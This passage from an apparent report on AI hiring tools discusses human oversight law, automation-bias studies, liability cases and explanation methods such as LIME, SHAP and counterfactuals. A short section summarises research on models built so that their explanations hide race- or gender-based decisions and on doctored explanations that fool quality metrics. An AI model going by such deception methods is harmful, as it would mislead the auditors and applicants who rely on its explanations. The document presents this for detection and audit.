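*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a person who oversees an AI system. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" watches and steps in when necessary, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. Article 14 of the AI Act allows all three. California's test, which Zweifel-Keegan sets out, requires a person in the loop.

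| | Article 14 of the AI Act | California's three-part test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Providers must design high-risk systems for human oversight | Human involvement takes a tool outside the rules on automated decisions |
| Understanding | The overseer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Analysis | No duty to review every decision | The reviewer analyses the output and other relevant information |
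| Power | The overseer can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system | The reviewer can make or change the decision |

The AI Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. But a recruiter who knows about the bias can still be subject to it, and neither law requires the employer to show that its reviewers catch errors.

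A token review also fails to satisfy EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. So if recruiters almost always follow the hiring tool's scores, the company that calculates them may be making automated decisions, even though a recruiter signs each rejection.

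### Whether reviewers correct errors

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control the bias.

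For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did. Some participants who rated the advice as poor still made different choices after seeing it.

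The participants were not professional recruiters, and because the four candidates were similar, following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. The experiment does not show that people would reject a much better candidate on the AI's advice. But real recruiters also often choose between similar candidates, and a bias that affects only those choices can still change a group's selection rate considerably.

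Professionals relied less on the AI in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Germany and Italy, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

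Participants chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it gave the two clearly different grades. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. Human reviewers can therefore pass on an AI's bias even if they often ignore its advice.

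Training and experience don't fully protect human reviewers from being misled by wrong AI advice. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, some doctors received erroneous advice and others error-free advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) puts the loss of accuracy from wrong advice at 14 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

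#### A case where people helped

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The portal's software recommends candidates from a CV database, and its recruiters decide whom to contact, using the recommendations, their own searches or both. The researchers measured the balance between men and women with a ratio like the impact ratio.

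| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who checked the recommendations had a ratio of 0.79 among the candidates they took from the AI's list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards, so searching beyond the list produced much of the benefit.

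The recruiters chose which vacancies to use the AI for, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the result. The portal also hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, which many employers don't do. Kaya works for Jobindex. The study measured the balance between men and women, but could not show whether the chosen candidates were hired.

In testing, the hiring tool rejected 1,456 applicants, of whom 100 were qualified. A recruiter who reads only the selected applications won't find any of them. Spending three minutes on each rejected application would take about 73 hours. The employer could instead have someone read all the rejected applications with scores from 60 to 69 and a random sample of the rest.

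#### How the design of the review matters

Whether reviewers disagree with an AI depends partly on how much effort it takes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors.

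The longer report on the experiment in Germany and Italy, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), makes the common recommendation that reviewers have a way to justify overruling the AI. These justifications are useful, but if only overruling requires one, a busy recruiter will find it easier to agree with the AI. The employer could ask for a one-sentence reason whether the recruiter accepts or overrules the AI's recommendation.

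Assistance works better when reviewers can check it quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met a list of legal requirements. An assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than 25%. In hiring, reviewers can check a diploma or a date of employment in the same way, but no document can confirm whether an applicant will be good at the job.

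A clearer display does not always make human review more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new interface for checking the work of AI agents. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An employer that relied on its recruiters' opinion of such an interface would overestimate how much it improved their accuracy.

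Frequent disagreement does not prove that the review is good either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study of 15 service firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to hire worse employees. The employer therefore needs to know whether overruling the tool improves decisions. The test with deliberately wrong scores can help if the employer hides those scores in the recruiters' normal work and compares the results for men and women.

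### Reviewers who only absorb the blame

A reviewer may have no real control over a system and still take the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian. The car's human operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but federal accident investigators faulted the company for assessing risk poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Uber shared the blame with the operator because it had designed a job that people do badly.

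A recruiter with 500 applications to approve in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and taking longer creates a backlog. If the recruiter simply follows the tool's recommendations, the employer can still say that a human made every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes responsibility to a person only if they understood the system and could influence it, and this recruiter may not meet either condition.

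The objection is a good reason not to rely on a reviewer in place of testing the tool, but it doesn't justify removing reviewers, who can notice things that no score includes. Reviewers need enough time, the application as well as the score, and permission to disagree without harming their performance rating. They also need to know when to overrule the tool, which the professionals in Germany and Italy said was unclear to them. If the employer can't provide these conditions, it should describe the process as automated and accept the duties that follow.

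### Fines and compensation

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those for high-risk systems. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaching its duties for high-risk systems. The hiring company, with a turnover of €4 million, could be fined up to €120,000.

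That is less than the €193,000 or more estimated in the Commission's study for setting up a quality management system, so a small provider might find it cheaper to risk the fine. The authorities' power to take the tool off the market is a stronger deterrent. The rejected applicants receive nothing from the fine and have to bring their own claims.

#### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a case against the software company Workday may decide whether applicants can sue the vendor of a hiring tool directly. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court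 found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make the company their "agent".

In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Mobley had to clear only a "low bar" to get this ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday has since argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let applicants sue over a neutral practice with unequal effects, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts in other regions have taken that view.

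In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, which discusses an order from March, that a court deciding a motion to dismiss asks whether there would be a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true.

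If the agent theory succeeds, it will help people who apply to employers that know little about the tool they bought. A single case could also cover applicants to many employers, which would make a pattern easier to detect. But a vendor may not know which threshold a customer chose, so courts would still have to separate the effects of the tool from those of its settings.

#### The new Product Liability Directive

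The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer by proving that the product was defective and caused the damage, without having to prove carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

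The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves. A patient harmed by a defective diagnostic system could therefore claim compensation under the directive, but an applicant who only lost the chance of a job could not. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

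A rejected applicant in Germany therefore still depends mainly on discrimination law. If the applicant can present facts that suggest discrimination, such as a low impact ratio, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. If the applicant would not have got the job even without discrimination, compensation for the rejection itself is limited to three months' pay, an amount few people will go to court for.

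## Deciding what must be explained, and to whom

A rejected applicant needs to know the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it. Recruiters, auditors and developers also need explanations, but for other purposes.

Suppose someone applies for a job as a payroll clerk and scores 60, ten points below the threshold. The tool counted only two of the applicant's six years of payroll experience, because it did not recognise "wages officer", the job title they held for the other four.

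| Audience | What they want to do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Understand, correct or contest the decision | The tool counted two years of experience, and five would have been enough |
| The recruiter | Decide how far to trust the score | The tool sometimes misses experience under unusual job titles |
| An auditor or regulator | Test whether the tool meets the rules | Error rates for each group, the test method and the means to repeat the test |
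| The developer | Repair the fault | The version, the text as the tool read it and the category it gave each job title |

One explanation rarely serves all four. The developer's log would be too detailed for the applicant, and the applicant could not learn from the auditor's error rates which line of the CV the tool had misread. An explanation of this one decision also would not show whether the tool overlooks women's work more often than men's.

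### Duties in the EU

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers, such as recruiters, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. The article doesn't directly give job applicants anything, but an employer can't explain an applicant's score if the provider never supplied the means to do so.

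If the applicant asks, Article 86 requires the employer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that are based on the output of most listed high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the applicant considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The rules that make a recruitment tool high-risk start on 2 December 2027, so the right probably has no effect in hiring before then.

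The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) settled what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

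The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

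An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose much more to the woman it had scored, including the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months. With that list, she could have checked whether the explanation was true. The CJEU instead ruled that the agency must give material containing trade secrets or other people's data to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. National law may not impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

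This protects secrets without letting a company judge its own claim to secrecy. But the person affected often can't verify the explanation alone and has to persuade an authority or a court to look into it.

### Duties in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for denying credit or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing "internal standards" or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Regulation B has no exemption for models that are hard to explain.

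No general federal rule of this kind covers hiring, but Colorado will have one from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an employer to give notice before it uses a covered tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must send a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the personal data it used. Applicants can have factual errors in those data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores, so the payroll applicant could dispute the two years but not the 60.

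The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules went further, calling for specific principal reasons, the applicant's score, and any inferences that counted against them, such as a guess at their social status from their address and work history. An employer that could not accurately explain the tool's influence would break the rules, so it could not use a tool for these decisions if the supplier couldn't provide reasons. The attorney general has since adopted final rules, and employers should check their wording against the draft.

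The draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a specific reason, but this identifies only the data, not what was wrong with them. Similarly, a payroll applicant who read "work experience" would not learn that the tool had counted only two years. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong.

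California requires more of the explanation before the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, businesses must give people a notice before or when they collect the personal information. The notice covers the categories of information that affect the output, how the business will use the output, and what happens to people who opt out. After a decision, people can ask what the tool was for, how it processed their information, what the output was and how the business used it. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess someone's ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The hiring company's customers would probably claim this exception, but the tool's lower recall for women makes the claim harder to defend.

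Explanations can also arrive too late, since an employer can easily fill a vacancy within the time allowed for a response. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a comment from a lenders' association, notes that Colorado's August draft matched California's deadlines for consumer requests, which are ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to answer it.

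### Three notices to one applicant

The employer could reject the payroll applicant in several ways. This notice is too vague:

> Thank you for your interest. After careful consideration, we have decided not to take your application further. Other candidates were a closer match for our requirements.

This one gives the formula:

> Your score was 100/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.92 + 0.18x₁ + 0.22x₂ + … + 0.03x₄₁. Your value of z was 0.405, which gives a score of 60. The threshold was 70.

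The applicant could act on this one:

> We will not be inviting you to an interview for the post of payroll clerk. An automated tool gave your application 60 points out of 100, and we invite everyone who scores at least 70. Nobody here read your application before this decision. You scored below 70 mainly because the tool counted two years of payroll experience and found no payroll certificate. You would have scored 72 with five years of experience, or 65 with two years and a certificate. The tool took these facts from the CV you sent us on 11 January. If they are wrong, you can reply by 29 January. We will correct them, and a recruiter who can change the decision will read your application before we fill the post. The link below shows the data we used, the tool's name, version and developer, and your other rights.

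The table shows whether each notice would suffice as an answer to an applicant who has asked for an explanation. Only Colorado requires the employer to send an explanation without being asked, so elsewhere the vague letter becomes a breach only if the employer can't give a better explanation on request.

| Duty | Vague notice | Formula | Usable notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Fails, because it gives no data or logic | Fails, because the applicant can't follow it | Probably meets it |
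| AI Act, Article 86 | Fails, because it hides the tool's role | Fails, because it is neither clear nor meaningful | Probably meets it |
| Colorado's statute and August draft | Fails, because it omits the tool and the reasons | Fails, because it gives no reasons in plain language | Meets it if the link works and leads to everything required |
| California's right of access | Fails | Gives the output but not the tool's purpose | Meets most of it, but the employer must add how the tool processed the other data |

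None of these letters can replace the notices that California and Colorado require before the employer uses the tool. They also do not satisfy Article 13, because the duty it imposes is owed to the employer.

The formula is the most complete of the three, and an engineer with the list of inputs could check the arithmetic. But the applicant doesn't know that x₁ stands for years of payroll experience or that the tool set it to 2. The third notice leaves out 39 of the 41 inputs but is far more useful, because the applicant can compare "two years" with their own CV. An applicant who has only two years can't correct anything, but learns what would have changed the result.

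The third notice is only as reliable as the method that picks its reasons. If the certificate made no difference to the score, the applicant might pay for a course and get the same result next time.

### Objections to giving reasons

A common objection is that giving reasons reveals trade secrets. Colorado's October draft would let people obtain the final score or ranking, and Crenshaw warns that someone could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. In principle, a competitor who knew the form of the equation above and the value of every input could work out all 41 weights and the constant from the exact scores of 42 well-chosen fake applications.

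In practice, a competitor would rarely know how the tool turns a CV into 41 numbers. The employer can also round the scores and watch for batches of near-identical applications. One applicant's score and two reasons reveal very little. Where a real conflict remains, the EU lets an authority or a court decide. This is better for applicants than Colorado's statute, which lets an employer withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the applicant it is doing so, without requiring an independent check of the claim first.

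Employers also worry that applicants will game the criteria. An applicant who learns that a payroll certificate raises the score may earn one, which does the employer no harm. Another may just paste the word "certificate" into their CV. If that works, the tool is measuring wording rather than qualifications, and keeping the reasons secret mostly helps applicants who can pay a CV consultant to find this out. Secrecy is easier to justify for fraud detection, where the people most interested in the criteria are those trying to evade them. Colorado's statute accordingly exempts disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programs.

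A more serious worry is that an explanation can satisfy people without informing them. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. With the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% did, almost as many as with a real reason. For 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped. People who have lost the chance of a job may likewise read more critically, but an employer shouldn't assume that a notice informs people because few complain.

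A better test would give volunteers several versions of a notice, with an error planted in the facts behind the decision, and count how many volunteers find it. The payroll notice passes if readers with six years of experience notice that it says "two years". Asking them whether the letter was clear or fair would measure their opinion of it, not their ability to find the error.

### Rights that people seldom use

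A right to an explanation on request helps only people who know about it and take the trouble to ask. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many such requests they receive, so figures are scarce. American health insurance offers a rough comparison, because patients receive reasons for a refusal and can appeal. The health policy organisation KFF found that in 2023, patients with plans from the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that patients appealed. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate would likely be lower if patients appealed every denial. Even so, many patients who didn't appeal must have had a good case.

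Job applicants may be even less likely to object, because they can apply elsewhere and may not want to annoy an employer. If 1% of the 1,456 people the tool rejected in testing asked for a review, about 15 people would ask. If qualified and unqualified people were equally likely to ask, only one of the 100 qualified applicants would be among them.

Sending reasons automatically, as Colorado requires, removes the first obstacle. Applicants still can't sue under the Colorado statute, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The privacy group EPIC testified in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

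Low use is a poor argument for abolishing the right, because one good complaint can help people who never complained. If the payroll applicant points out the missing four years, the employer can search its records for everyone else whose CV lists "wages officer" and rescore them too, instead of correcting only the one applicant's score. It can also tell the provider, whose other customers probably have the same problem.

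## Computing explanations for a scoring system

The notice to the payroll applicant gave two years of experience and a missing certificate as the main reasons for a score of 60. The method used to extract reasons from the tool affects which ones are found. Four methods are common for systems that turn a set of facts into a score.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
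| Readable model | Past cases described by a few meaningful inputs | A model short enough to follow by hand | Important decisions based on structured data |
| LIME | One application and the ability to run the model | A short list of inputs with weights | Finding faults during development |
| SHAP | The same, plus a comparison group | The points each input adds to or takes from the average score | Showing how an applicant differs from that group |
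| Counterfactual explanation | One application, the ability to run the model and a list of inputs that may change | A change that would have altered the outcome | Telling an applicant what to correct or do differently |

The last three are "post hoc" methods, which means that they explain a finished model by changing its inputs and recording the scores.

### Models simple enough to read

To get a readable model, developers restrict its form before they train it. They choose a few inputs that mean something to a recruiter and allow only a short list of rules or a table of points. Software then finds the rules or points that best fit past applications, and the developers test the result on applications they held back. A readable hiring tool might look like this:

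> Start with 20 points. Add 5 for each year of relevant experience, up to eight years. Add 6 for each of the five required skills. Subtract 10 for a career gap of more than a year.

An applicant with four years of experience, all five skills and a gap gets 20 + 20 + 30 − 10 = 60 points. Anyone can see that the gap lowered the score by ten points and that two more years of experience would have made up for it. This explanation can't misrepresent the model, because it is the calculation the model uses to produce the score.

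An explainable scoring formula needs few, readable inputs as well as a simple form. The formula in the payroll applicant's second notice was also built on a weighted sum, but it had 41 inputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. If a language model decides which skills a CV shows, the recruiter can follow only the last step of the calculation.

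### Local approximation (LIME)

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It replaces a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right for applications similar to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the application into parts that a person would recognise, such as words.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
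3. Run the copies through the model and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few parts, perhaps six, that best matches the scores, with close copies counting most.

The weights in that sum are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model was right 94% of the time on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same headers.

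LIME is best suited to helping developers check a scoring system. A developer can investigate a reason that looks odd, so a false one does little harm, whereas an applicant has no way to find out that the reason they received is false.

If the model's scores change sharply and unevenly around an application, no weighted sum will match them well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. However, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested grouping a numerical input, such as years of experience, into bands, and found that this measure stayed almost constant even when LIME's explanations differed. With five or more bands, the explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data, so a user comparing two single runs could not have told a real change from noise. The top-ranked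 inputs stayed the same.

### Shapley values (SHAP)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a model's score among its inputs and called the method SHAP.

Suppose another applicant scores 60, when the average applicant scores 50, and a simplified version of the tool has only three inputs: experience (E), skills match (S) and career gap (G). SHAP first calculates the expected score when only some of the applicant's inputs are known. To find the expected score for experience alone, the software keeps the applicant's experience, fills in the other two inputs from past applicants, and averages the resulting scores.

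| Known facts | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| E | 56 |
| S | 62 |
| G | 44 |
| E and S | 70 |
| E and G | 48 |
| S and G | 54 |
| All three | 60 |

The effect of an input depends on which other inputs are already known. The career gap lowers the expected score by 6 points if it comes first (from 50 to 44) and by 10 if it comes last (from 70 to 60). SHAP averages the effect over every possible order.

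| Order | E | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, S, G | +6 | +14 | −10 |
| E, G, S | +6 | +12 | −8 |
| S, E, G | +8 | +12 | −10 |
| S, G, E | +6 | +12 | −8 |
| G, E, S | +4 | +12 | −6 |
| G, S, E | +6 | +10 | −6 |
| **Average** | **+6** | **+12** | **−8** |

The contributions add up to +10, the difference between this applicant and the average one. The general formula gives the same results without listing the orders:

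φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(T) is the expected score when the inputs in the set T are known. The sum covers every set T that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. For experience, the formula gives ⅓ × 6 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅙ × 4 + ⅓ × 6 = 6.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only SHAP has three properties: the contributions add up to the score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to make that input matter more. These properties make SHAP a fair way to divide up a score, but they don't guarantee that the result answers an applicant's question.

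The full calculation is possible only for models with few inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations of known facts, but 41 inputs have about 2.2 trillion. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

#### The comparison group

The average of 50 depends on the background data, which are the applications the software uses to fill in the unknown inputs. If the company used only applications from people it had invited, whose average score might be 80, the applicant's contributions would have to add up to −20. A skills match that was a strength compared with all applicants could become a weakness.

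Neither result is wrong. The second group seems to suit a rejected applicant better, since they probably want to know what separated them from the people who were invited. However, using such a group may make the explanation harder to understand and less stable. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of filling in unknown inputs, and the one that used cases with a chosen model output was among those that participants found confusing. It was also very sensitive to small changes in the input. The company should state in the explanation which group it used.

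#### Correlated inputs

Filling in unknown inputs is harder when inputs are related to each other. Suppose the software keeps an applicant's 20 years of experience and takes the age from a random past applicant, who is 23. The model then scores a person who can't exist, and that score affects the explanation. The usual alternative is to draw the unknown inputs only from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. As *RelShap* (2026) notes, this preserves the relationships between inputs, but the software has to estimate them and may do so badly.

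Drawing only from similar people also changes what the explanation means. Suppose a model uses experience and ignores age, but age and experience always rise together. An applicant's experience puts them 10 points above average. If the software fills in values at random, experience gets +10 and age gets 0. If it draws only from similar people, knowing the age reveals the experience, so each input gets +5. The second explanation would suggest age discrimination by a model that never used age. The first could reassure an auditor too much, because older and younger applicants still get different scores.

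*RelShap* proposes excluding impossible combinations, however the software fills in the unknowns. This would rule out a 23-year-old with 20 years of experience, but it would not settle how to divide credit between two inputs that carry the same information.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the company trains its tool twice and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying on years of experience and the other on years since graduation. A faithful ranking puts a different input first for each version, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one version. The company can avoid this by not ranking the two inputs against each other, for example by reporting them together as "length of career".

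### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. The applicant with three inputs would be told, "With no career gap, you would have scored 72 and we would have invited you."

To find a counterfactual, the software searches for the smallest change to the application that brings the score to 70. The developers first have to decide which inputs may change and how to compare the changes. A year of experience and a certificate have no common unit, so which change is smallest depends on the scale the developers choose. The software then runs the model on the altered application to confirm the result.

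In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that such explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future. Knowing about the career gap doesn't help the applicant get a different result, because nobody can undo a gap. But it may be very useful for contesting the decision. For example, if the tool counted two years of study as a gap, the applicant can have the error corrected.

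Several changes may lead to an invitation, and the company can choose which one to report. If two more years of experience would also have raised the score to 71, the company could mention only the experience and never reveal that the tool penalises gaps. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a provider can often leave sensitive inputs out of its explanations without saying anything false.

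#### Why −8 and +12 are both right

SHAP attributed −8 points to the career gap, but removing the gap raises the score by 12. A recruiter who added 8 points back would get 68 and wrongly conclude that the applicant would have been rejected even without the gap.

The −8 is the gap's share of the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's, while the counterfactual compares the applicant with an otherwise identical person who has no gap. The expected score of 70 for experience and skills without the gap also differs from the counterfactual score, because it averages over past applicants, some of whom had gaps. An applicant who wants to know whether they missed the interview because of the gap needs the counterfactual.

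Neither figure shows that penalising gaps is justified. To find out, the company would have to check whether people with career gaps do worse in the job, and whether the penalty falls mainly on women or on people who have been ill. Based on the explanation, the company could still test how far recall for women rises from 74% when it removes the gaps from its 2,000 test applications and scores them again.

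### Explanations that contradict each other

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted a criminal risk rating from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some people. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, practitioners either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

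LIME and SHAP measure different things, so some disagreement between them is harmless. Disagreement between two runs of the same method is harder to excuse. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same refusal of credit twice, using the same model and input but different random samples of background data. The top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, the state of the current account and credit history in the second.

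Hwang and colleagues found such changes across four datasets and several kinds of model, even when the model was confident in its prediction. They used 100 background cases, a common choice in SHAP tutorials. They cite a study in which 1,000 cases gave steadier results but took longer to compute. Condensing the background data into a few typical cases also made the runs agree more, but they could agree on explanations that differed sharply from those based on all the data.

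#### Models built to deceive

A dishonest provider can also design a model so that its explanations hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender. In the simplest version of their test, the explanations failed to show race or gender as the main reason for at least 84% of people. Such a model still treats real people unequally, so comparing the groups' selection rates on real applications would expose it.

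Automatic quality scores for explanations are a weaker defence. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the deception and tested whether these scores distinguish doctored explanations from correct ones. In one case, the doctored explanations scored higher than the correct ones on a common measure. An auditor should therefore not accept a SHAP chart as evidence that a tool doesn't discriminate.

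### What mathematicians have ruled out

A positive contribution doesn't guarantee that more of that input would raise the score, though many people read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score and which treat each input separately when the model does. It proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the contributions can't be sure of predicting how the score responds to a change in an input any better than by guessing.

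The reason is that SHAP also depends on how the model scores people very unlike the applicant. SHAP can give the career gap the same −8 in two models, even though shortening the gap raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is usually this bad. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran tests on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost every test, while LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

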